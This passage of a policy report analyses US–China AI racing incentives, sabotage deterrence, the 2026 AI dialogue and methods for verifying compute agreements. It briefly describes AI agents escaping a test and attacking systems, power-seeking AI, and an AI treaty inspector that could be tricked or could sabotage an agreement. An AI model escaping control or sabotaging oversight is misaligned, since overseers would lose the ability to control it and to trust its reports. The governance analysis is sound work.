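The danger of war comes partly from nuclear weapons, because AI might be able to find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country needs to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, but a government that fears losing its deterrent might still strike early in a crisis. A government might also attack a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries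 have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

On loss of control, *Against racing to AGI* argues that aligning AI with its makers' goals would remove only one of five dangers. The makers could still misuse it, a rival could start a preventive war, a series of disruptions could bring down institutions, and people could gradually hand over power to AI because competition leaves them little choice. To see how such dangers add up, give each an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total is 23%. If racing raises each to 8%, the total is 34%. (These percentages are invented.)

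Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Some remedies are laws, treaties and institutional changes, which better models can't speed up much.

The country that wins the AI race may also gain less than Aschenbrenner expects. It may not be able to dominate a rival whose AI is only slightly worse. It might need a huge lead, and rivals can shorten a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the project.

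*Against racing to AGI* expresses these arguments as payoffs. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone racer gets 4, two restrained states get 3 each, two racers get 2 each, and a state that holds back alone gets 0. The dangers of a race reduce the payoff of two racers to 1 each, and doubts about the prize reduce a lone racer's payoff to 3. If the rival holds back, a state then gets 3 whether or not it races. But if the rival races, racing is still better (1 instead of 0), so a state with any doubt about its rival would race.

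Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a state's choice influences its rival's. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back if the state does, and *q* the probability that the rival holds back if the state races. With these payoffs, restraint is better when 3*p* > 1 + 2*q*. If the rival always races when the state does, *p* only has to exceed one third. If the rival has an even chance of holding back when the state races, *p* has to exceed two thirds. If the state's choice has no influence on the rival's, racing is always at least as good as restraint. These thresholds are rough because the payoffs are only meant to rank the outcomes, but the argument clearly depends on the rival noticing restraint and responding to it.

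Whether China is racing therefore matters, and Rendall and colleagues think it isn't obviously racing. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American organisations and individuals created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance. Neither country is yet developing AI with the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese developers give away many of their best models. This is decent evidence about China's public policy but weak evidence about its secret plans, and Alibaba's announcement counts against the view that China isn't racing. If it isn't, an American sprint could prompt it to start.

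Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States would use a large lead well. An American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then force China to accept its safety regime. It would also have to want such a regime, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. A government that has spent years telling its citizens that every month counts may also find it hard to slow down.

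### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues try to find out when a state would choose a pause purely for its own benefit. In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause:

1. A safe victory is worth 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states *C*.
2. If a state races and wins, it causes a catastrophe with probability *r*. Roussel and colleagues set this at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that wins after pausing causes none.
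3. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by *k*. In the paper's first example, *k* is about 4.5, which turns an even contest into one that the racer wins 82% of the time.

Let *d* be a state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice. In terms of these quantities, the paper's results say that a state does better to pause when

*C* > *W* × *d* × (1 − 1/*k*) ÷ *r* − 1, if the rival pauses, and

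*C* > *W* × *d* × (*k* − 1) × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* − 1, if the rival races.

The second threshold is much higher, because a state that pauses alone loses most of its chance of winning, and its rival remains dangerous. The table below shows the thresholds for two evenly matched states under different beliefs. Each later row changes one belief from the first row.

| Belief | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
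| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% risk, a rival's victory is worth nothing, *k* = 4.5 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The risk is 5% | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| The risk is 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| A rival's victory is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| A rival's victory is as bad as one's own is good | 4.2 | 18.7 |
| Racing only doubles the odds of winning (*k* = 2.1) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, a state joins a pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. If this ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, in which both states pause if each trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each state pauses regardless of what the other does.

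The fifth row comes closest to Aschenbrenner's view. Roussel and colleagues don't cover it, because they assume that a rival's safe victory never has negative value. For someone who expects permanent tyranny after a Chinese victory, the catastrophe has to be much worse to justify a pause. But even that expectation can't easily explain a refusal to pause if the catastrophe is human extinction. A state that considers extinction 100 times as bad as victory is good should join a pause if it puts the risk above about 0.8%, even with the beliefs in the fifth row. To prefer racing, it has to think that the risk is tiny, that extinction is not so much worse than losing, or that the rival would cheat.

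The model's "moratorium" differs from what most people mean by the word, though. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and it does so without any danger. If a pause instead stops all work on superintelligence, a state that breaks it is sure to win. At a 15% risk, a joint stop is then better than racing alone if

*C* > (0.85 − *v*) ÷ 0.15,

where *v* is the value of the present situation. If a state considers the present halfway between defeat (0) and victory (1), *C* has to exceed 2.3. If it considers the present no better than defeat, *C* has to exceed 5.7.

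As in the simple games, how bad a state thinks its rival's victory would be matters here only if the rival might cheat. But in this version neither state would stop alone, since that would guarantee the rival's victory without making a catastrophe less likely. A real moratorium therefore needs verification even when both states are very afraid of superintelligence.

### What a lead changes

If the risk is 15%, a rival's victory is worth nothing and *k* is 4.5, the outcome under Roussel and colleagues' formulas depends on the size of the lead. The table shows the values of *C* that produce each outcome.

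| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | Below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | – | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | – | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

The last row gives Aschenbrenner some support. A leader with a 90% chance of winning pauses unilaterally once *C* exceeds 1. It would still win about two times in three against a laggard that kept racing, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 15% to 5%. Fudenberg and Koh found that a long lead made a firm less willing to slow down, but firms in their model earn more at every moment that they are ahead, whereas in this model only the final victory counts.

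The laggard has the opposite incentive. The further behind it is, the more likely it is to lose if both pause, so the more tempted it is to gamble. Keeping a long lead may therefore make the United States more willing to slow down and China less willing. A moderate lead can be worse for cooperation than no lead. At a *C* of 2, for example, evenly matched states could both pause, but both race if the leader has a 75% chance of winning.

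Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model the gap in knowledge between two states, their enmity and how much performance they give up for safety. Their model suggests instead that a moderately hostile laggard holds back until it draws level, so export controls that preserve the lead may reduce the danger.

Whether a state that is far behind gains from slowing down depends largely on whether it can cause a catastrophe without winning the race. Roussel and colleagues assume that it can't, so it risks little by racing. If using an unsafe system is dangerous even for a state that loses, then racing carries a real risk for a small chance of victory, and the state may do better to wait. The attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to think losing states can be dangerous, because it suggests that an AI system can do damage long before anyone has won.

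The last row of the table of beliefs matters for what states should tell each other. Two evenly matched states need much less fear of catastrophe to pause when racing brings only a small advantage, but they have strong reason to race when a small advantage is decisive. Learning that they are level may therefore reassure two governments if they think a few months' lead makes little difference, and alarm them if they think it will be decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generally support public information about capabilities, but they found the same exception when a small advantage is decisive.

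Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of losing control is growing and making a stable moratorium more plausible. They cite open letters, polls, the safety summit that Britain held in 2023, and an executive order by President Biden. But Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and most of their evidence concerns researchers and the public, while the model depends on what the two governments believe. The three papers that question racing aren't independent of each other, since Dung co-wrote all of them. Two of Roussel's co-authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to ban superintelligence in October 2025.

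### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

If neither state trusts the other to pause, each could threaten to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and strike data centres as a last resort. If both states expected this, neither would try to build superintelligence, because the project would fail and might start a war.

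Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take the fear of a rival's victory seriously, but they use it as a reason to stop the race. They compare continuing it to "global Russian roulette", in which several states each accept a double-digit risk of losing control because they consider defeat even worse. Sabotage also costs much less than trying to win.

The threat works only if the state making it can find the project and stop it. Suppose a state gains 10 points if its secret project succeeds and loses 5 if a rival destroys it. The state will try unless the rival can stop more than two thirds of such projects. If the rival detects 80% of them and 80% of its attacks succeed, it stops 64%, which is slightly too few to deter the state.

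Detection may be fairly easy as long as frontier training needs enormous data centres. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that algorithms and chips keep improving, so a state will eventually need fewer chips, perhaps spread over many places. Destroying a building also doesn't destroy what researchers have learned in it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to delay superintelligence, not to prevent it permanently. Supporters of deterrence can reply that a delay is most of what they want, since it gives safety research and diplomacy time to catch up.

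False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 50 data centres, one of which houses a forbidden project. The agency recognises the project 90% of the time and wrongly suspects each of the 49 other centres 5% of the time. On average it raises 0.9 correct alarms and about 2.5 false ones, so almost three quarters of its alarms are wrong. Hacking an innocent data centre would be a serious provocation, and bombing one could start a nuclear war.

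The risk of escalation may grow as security improves. A leading project could use its own AI to fix vulnerabilities and watch for intruders until covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer work, which would leave its rival only missiles to stop it with. Both sides also have to know how far a project can go before its rival attacks. This limit is harder to identify than with nuclear weapons, because AI capabilities change constantly and are difficult to measure. A government that doesn't believe in superintelligence might cross the limit without realising that its rival was ready to attack.

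Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang try to reduce these dangers by keeping missiles as a last resort and recommending that states build data centres far from cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race without deterrence also makes nuclear war more likely, and they can't say which danger is greater. They also worry that states would train AI systems to police and outwit their rivals, which may encourage the power-seeking that makes AI hard to control. States might train such systems anyway, though.

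The threat of sabotage seems most useful as a backup to an agreement. If both states had agreed on a limit and could check that it was being kept, either would be less likely to attack because of a mistake, and a state tempted to cheat would risk sabotage, not just a protest. Without an agreement, each state would decide for itself what its rival is allowed to build.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

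Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a government dialogue on AI, as The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports. Chinese and American officials held a first session during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel to notify each other of AI incidents.

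The U.S. and China made almost the same announcement, but they disagreed on what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI, which he uses to mean AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
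| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The disagreement matters because an agreement that limited "superintelligence" would have to define the word, and one side uses it for everything from chatbots to machines that could take over the world.

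The governments also want different things from the dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which Trump would presumably consider globalist regulation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and ways to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities from non-state groups. These subjects are promising because neither government gains if a terrorist group gets such a weapon, but the governments can discuss them without slowing down their own developers.

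Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent had said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

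The main result concerned military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more vaguely that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Xi and Biden had agreed in 2024 that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described goes further, but it does not define a major action, and neither side can easily tell whether the other's weapons comply.

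China's account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, while The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says the leaders also agreed on basic safety rules, but it doesn't specify the rules, and Bessent's remarks don't confirm the agreement. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the promised November exchange or whether officials were to meet separately.

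These agreements do not limit how fast either country develops AI. Days before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports, and China threatened to retaliate. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What an incident channel can do

An incident channel can stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If a swarm of American AI agents, like the one that attacked Hugging Face, broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers. The United States could quickly call to explain that the agents had escaped from a test and how to shut them down. China might not believe the explanation, but it could check whether the instructions worked.

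The channel could also lead a state to raise its estimate of the danger, if it learns that the other nearly lost control of a system. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an evenly matched state needs a *C* of 6.8 to join a pause if it estimates the risk at 5%, but only 1.6 if it estimates the risk at 15%. A few frank accident reports might therefore do more to bring about a pause than many general statements about human control.

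But frank reports can harm the state that makes them, because they reveal what its systems can do and where its security is weak. Reports of the most alarming incidents reveal the most. In September the governments had not settled which incidents to report, what information to share or when the channel would open, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. It would help to have a short list of incidents that governments must report, such as any case in which an AI system escapes its developer's control and reaches computers abroad. Without such a list, each government can decide that it doesn't have to report its worst accidents.

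In a game of chicken, a call between two states could help them settle who yields. In a stag hunt, it could help them start a pause on the same day, if each could check that the other had paused. But a state can't prove over a call that it has stopped a training run, and the call doesn't reduce what either state gains by racing.

Deterrence by sabotage would make the channel between rival governments less trustworthy. Covert sabotage is supposed to look like a malfunction, so a government whose training run failed would call its rival to ask whether it was responsible, and the rival would say no in either case. The next time the rival called to report a genuine accident, the government would find it harder to believe. The channel may also be too slow if armed forces let AI make decisions in seconds, because fighting could start before officials find an interpreter.

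The two governments can also share safety methods, with or without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to pass on a good alignment method. Some methods also make AI more useful, though, and a state may keep those to itself.

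However, sharing safety methods can make a pause less attractive. If better methods cut the risk from racing from 15% to 5%, the world is safer even if both states keep racing. But an evenly matched state then needs a *C* of 6.8 instead of 1.6 to join a pause that would have removed the remaining risk. Sharing is still worthwhile if a pause was unlikely anyway. If the states were close to an agreement, they would do better to share the methods as part of it.

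## Checking that a rival state keeps an agreement

A government that stops training its most capable AI systems takes a risk if it can't tell whether its rival has stopped too. It can't rely on the rival's word. Watching the rival's data centres from outside isn't enough either, because a building full of chips looks much the same whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspecting the data centres from inside would reveal more, but it could also expose military and commercial secrets.

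### Four claims to check

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that both will run certain safety tests on models just below that limit. Each declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, divide the checking into four claims:

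1. The declared work took place as described.
2. The declared work followed the rules, so each model stayed below the limit and passed its tests.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The state has no undeclared data centres large enough to matter.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the claim its rival is worst at checking. If the rival would catch 90% of false declarations but find only 20% of hidden data centres, it has about a 20% chance of catching a well-planned violation. Better software for reading declarations wouldn't raise that chance.

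Some agreements need fewer checks because, in general, a state can more easily prove that it did something than that it did nothing else. If the two countries agreed only to test each model before releasing it, each could show that it had tested the released model without proving that it has no secret data centre.

### Why large training runs are easier to check

Most proposals for verification start by counting AI chips, because they come from a few factories and large numbers of them fill buildings. The other inputs to training are harder to track, since algorithms and data fit on a disk and electricity has many other uses.

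A modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, or about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 90 days. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations therefore needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

Research on better algorithms needs far less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (Nvidia's widely used AI chip), or around 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Eight H100s can perform that many operations, a hundred-thousandth of the large training run, in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could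 reliably find every group of chips that small.

Secret researchers would still face obstacles. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code of all training on monitored data centres and look for new methods. A secret laboratory could then make discoveries but couldn't use them on the largest computers. Few people, probably tens of thousands, can advance the frontier, and a ban would discourage most of them. Scher guesses that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. These obstacles would shrink if AI systems took over the research, because a state would then need chips but very few people.

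Better algorithms also weaken the limit itself, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of this reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. The table applies three rates to the run of 32,000 chips, assuming that the chips don't improve.

| Yearly reduction in compute | Chips needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
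| 3 times | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 10 times | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |
| 60 times | 540 | 9 | 1 |

If algorithms improve at the slowest rate, a violation would still need a sizeable facility after three years. At the fastest rate, the chips needed would fit in a cupboard after two. Governments can lower the limit as algorithms improve, but then they have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. An agreement meant to last for years therefore probably has to restrict some research as well, even though research is much harder to check.

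### The methods and their readiness

No single method can check all four claims well.

| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and intelligence | Large data centres, chip purchases, recruitment | Available | Seldom shows what the chips compute |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Could start soon | Depends on people's loyalty and courage |
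| On-site inspection | Number and type of chips, signs of tampering | Available if the host agrees | Takes many inspectors and isn't continuous |
| Chip register and location checks | Where chips go after they leave the factory | Within a few years | Misses smuggled chips and many older ones |
| Workload logs with partial re-computation | Whether declared work took place | Needs research | Relies on complete logs and trusted computers |
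| Sensors and network monitors outside the chips | Undeclared work in known data centres | Needs research | Imprecise |
| Functions built into the chips | A detailed record of all work | Many years | A state may tamper with chips it owns |

Satellites can find a large data centre by its buildings, power lines and heat. A state could put it underground or disguise it, but would then need more builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. High power use doesn't prove that a data centre is training AI, because climate simulations also need a lot of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training.

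Inspectors can learn much more, and there are precedents for letting them in. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. In the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of each other's nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, but none has ever used it. If governments consider such a right too confrontational to invoke, it may deter fewer violations than it seems to. Military sites that contain AI chips would be the hardest to open to inspectors.

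Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasise that physical access can often make up for missing technology. In the extreme case, each state switches off its AI chips and lets the other's inspectors confirm it. This needs no new technology, but the states could then neither use their existing AI systems nor train new ones. Better technology would mainly let them stop only the dangerous work.

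A register would record each chip's serial number and owner from the factory until its destruction. Several servers could check a chip's location by sending it coded messages and timing the replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from elsewhere.

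Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections within the group but only a slow one to the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for training a model efficiently across groups. Ansari is less hopeful, because researchers are quickly learning to train models over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, although it is unclear whether this can work for frontier models.

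Functions built into the chips could give the most complete record, but they are the furthest from use. According to Ansari, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and the new chips would take another four years to spread widely enough. Replacing existing chips sooner would be very expensive, with Baker and colleagues putting the cost at $120 billion for four million chips. Ansari thinks governments should aim for hardware that shows evidence of tampering, since no chip can withstand every attack by a state that owns it. Inspectors could then open a random sample and look for damage.

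### Checking one segment in a hundred

A rival doesn't have to repeat a whole training run to check it. In the method that Baker and colleagues call partial re-execution, a trusted computer repeats randomly chosen pieces:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves the state of the model and records the code and data it used in each segment.
2. It immediately gives the other side a cryptographic commitment to each record. This is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the record but no longer matches if anyone changes it.
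3. Later, the inspectors choose segments at random.
4. The trusted computer repeats those segments and compares the results with the saved ones. They only have to match approximately, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

Suppose 300 segments violate the agreement and inspectors check each segment with a probability of 1%. The chance that they miss all 300 is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

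| Offending segments | Chance of finding at least one when checking 1% | When checking 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Checking 1% of the 32,000-chip run would occupy about 320 similar chips for 90 days, which a government could easily afford. The method works best against long violations, which matter most.

Repeating logged segments works only if the logs are complete, because the inspectors can't repeat a segment that the developer left out. The inspectors therefore also have to account for every chip's time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days, and the forbidden run needs about 69 million. If the developer left that run out of the logs, about a third of the available time would be unexplained, and the inspectors would notice.

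Spreading the run across a whole country makes accounting much harder. If the country has five million chips, the run takes up only 0.6% of their time. Sensors that estimate chip use to within 5% would miss it, even if they covered every data centre. The precision they need depends on how well training works across many sites, so progress in distributed training worries people who work on verification. A state could also try to account for the missing hours with fake records of other work. Baker and colleagues list tests for such fabrication among the unsolved problems.

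The sampling arithmetic also applies to people who could report a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them did. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. But the chances aren't independent, because a state can choose loyal employees and watch them closely. Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers' families could help, but automation will reduce the number of people who would know about a violation.

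A government could also use verification methods aimed at people, such as employee monitoring and lie detectors, to persecute dissidents. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against developing better lie detectors.

### Inspecting data without revealing them

Neither country will hand the other its model weights, code or training data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a way for one side to examine such data without seeing them. Both sides would jointly guard a neutral data centre and use it as follows:

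1. They agree on a program and inspect its code.
2. The state under inspection brings its encrypted data, which have to match the commitments it made during training.
3. The program checks the data against the rules.
4. It releases a verdict, such as "below the limit" or "failed the safety test", and deletes everything else.

The inspecting state may also need to keep its tests secret. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons contains dangerous knowledge, and a state that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass. The program can hide the test from the inspected state and the model from the inspecting state.

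A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit, so a thousand verdicts reveal at most 125 bytes. The weights of a leading open-weight model take up about a terabyte. The inspecting state therefore can't steal a model this way if only verdicts leave the room. But an algorithmic secret can be much smaller, so both sides would have to limit the number and kind of questions.

The method requires the inspecting state to trust that the chips run the agreed program and that the data are the ones used in training. It also requires the inspected state to trust that nothing except the verdict gets out. Baker and colleagues suggest splitting control of the building, so that the inspecting state supplies and operates the computers while the inspected state guards the exits and blocks other signals.

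The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AISI and Anthropic have demonstrated a simpler version, in which they approved each other's code and ran it on private data. Harack thinks developers and regulators could use this approach widely today. It relies on confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Companies designed the feature for commercial customers, and Harack warns that it might not withstand attacks by the United States or China. The pilot shows that companies can give inspectors more access without revealing everything, but it doesn't show that two hostile states could rely on the method.

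A fixed program can count operations or run a standard test, but its programmers have to anticipate what a violation will look like. An AI inspector could follow up on suspicious findings, as a human inspector would, and the two sides could wipe its memory afterwards. Scher imagines an AI inspector that reads all the code and experiment records at a laboratory and reports only that a certain project breaks the rules. Human inspectors would have to make sure that the AI sees everything, that nobody can trick it with misleading text, and that it doesn't try to sabotage the agreement.

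Neither country will trust an AI inspector that the other has built, a problem that domestic regulators don't have. Each country could send its own inspector into the sealed room. If a finding required both inspectors to agree, each country could protect its own projects by building an inspector that never reports them. If one inspector's finding were enough for a penalty, each country could invent violations. It would be safer to let either inspector's finding trigger a closer look by people from both sides, but not a penalty. No one has yet shown that an AI inspector is reliable enough for this, and Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when one will be.

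Even a perfectly secret and honest test is useful only if it measures the danger. MIRI's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart warns that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them in 2026. It adds that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed frontier AI development.

### What states could verify now and later

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate several kinds of agreement, both today and after five years of serious effort.

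| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

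Harack and colleagues assume in their ratings that training works well across many sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover. If they are right that verification could work even under these conditions, it should be easier under more favorable ones.

By these ratings, Trump and Xi started with a subject that is unusually hard to check. The understanding that Bessent described in November concerns human control over military decisions, and neither side will let the other inspect its weapons' software. A limit on training in data centres would constrain the race more and should also become easier to verify.

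The later assessments are more cautious about the technology. Ansari finds that the hardware mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least mature. Scher is still uncertain how easily states could verify restrictions on research, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Scher and Thiergart had already concluded in 2024 that most methods needed years of development, but they still thought states with enough political will could verify many agreements very soon.

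These views are compatible if states accept intrusive inspections. On Ansari's estimates, functions built into chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, but Amodei fears a much more dangerous swarm of agents within six to 12 months. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors, informants, chip counts and intelligence agencies.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

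Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Barnett wants to preserve the option of limiting training compute, with all large groups of AI chips kept in monitored data centres. The table sorts the main threats to that option by how hard they would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Developments |
| --- | --- |
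| Reversible | States learn to evade chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections or won't enforce the rules |
| Difficult | Chips spread to many places; more factories make them; training works across small sites; society comes to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms need much less compute; someone trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model |

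A dangerous model is hard to deal with once it exists. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a model but only a few to run it, so governments would have to watch every group of chips that could run it. Training also leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants the limit in place before anyone trains such a model.

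Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes systems that would greatly help to build a more dangerous successor. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which suggests that the most advanced models may already be close to meeting this definition. However, a tool that speeds up human researchers is easier to contain than one that can do the research without them.

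Nobody knows how widely chips can spread, or how capable models can become, before control is lost for good. Barnett concludes from this that governments should act early. But the same reasoning would apply in any year, so it can't show that time is running out now. The evidence for that has to come from trends such as chip smuggling and distributed training. However, most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make almost all the advanced chips.

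The proposed first steps are much milder than a halt. Governments would find out where the chips are, require location checks in new ones, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They would also fund research on monitoring, make developers report capabilities and incidents, and exchange some of this information with rivals. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would probably kill everyone. Most of the steps would still be useful to a government that doesn't share that view and never wants to stop AI development.

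Barnett's most contentious proposal is to keep the chip supply chain concentrated, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment. Concentration makes chips easier to track, but it also gives the United States and its allies control over a technology that China needs. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict controls speed up a rival's own chip industry, which would end the concentration that the controls depend on. The controls could also make China less willing to admit inspectors, and an agreement can't work without China's cooperation.

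### After a breach

The first sign of a breach will usually be ambiguous. Suppose a data centre uses 8% more electricity than its declared work should need. The cause could be a secret training run, an inefficient program or a faulty cooling system. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly demanding responses: asking for an explanation, investigating the site, requiring more intrusive checks there, demanding that it pause, and finally imposing a partial penalty. Agreed deadlines for each step would prevent a guilty state from stalling until its model was finished.

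Inspectors also have to find out who is responsible for a violation. If a Chinese company broke the rules and the Chinese government reported it, the government was probably not involved. If the government should have noticed the violation but didn't report it, it may have approved of it. A duty to report domestic violations therefore helps an honest government show that it was not involved.

For serious breaches, Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the loss of shared benefits, cyberattacks and military strikes. The wronged state can also stop complying. The International Atomic Energy Agency reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a resolution. So the most credible penalty is probably that the other side resumes development, which also restarts the race. Barnett expects leaders who are frightened enough to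 stop their own development to be frightened enough to enforce the agreement. That is plausible when they sign it, but less so after several years without incident.

An AI agreement would need a way to suspend its limits quickly when there is strong evidence of cheating. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats START as perhaps the closest precedent. START's Article XVII let either side withdraw on six months' notice. The entire American lead in AI is about six months, so a state that had to wait that long after discovering a violation could fall badly behind.

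### How long detection may take

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms stop pacing if cheating can stay hidden for too long. States face the same problem, and they also need time to confirm a violation and restart their own projects.

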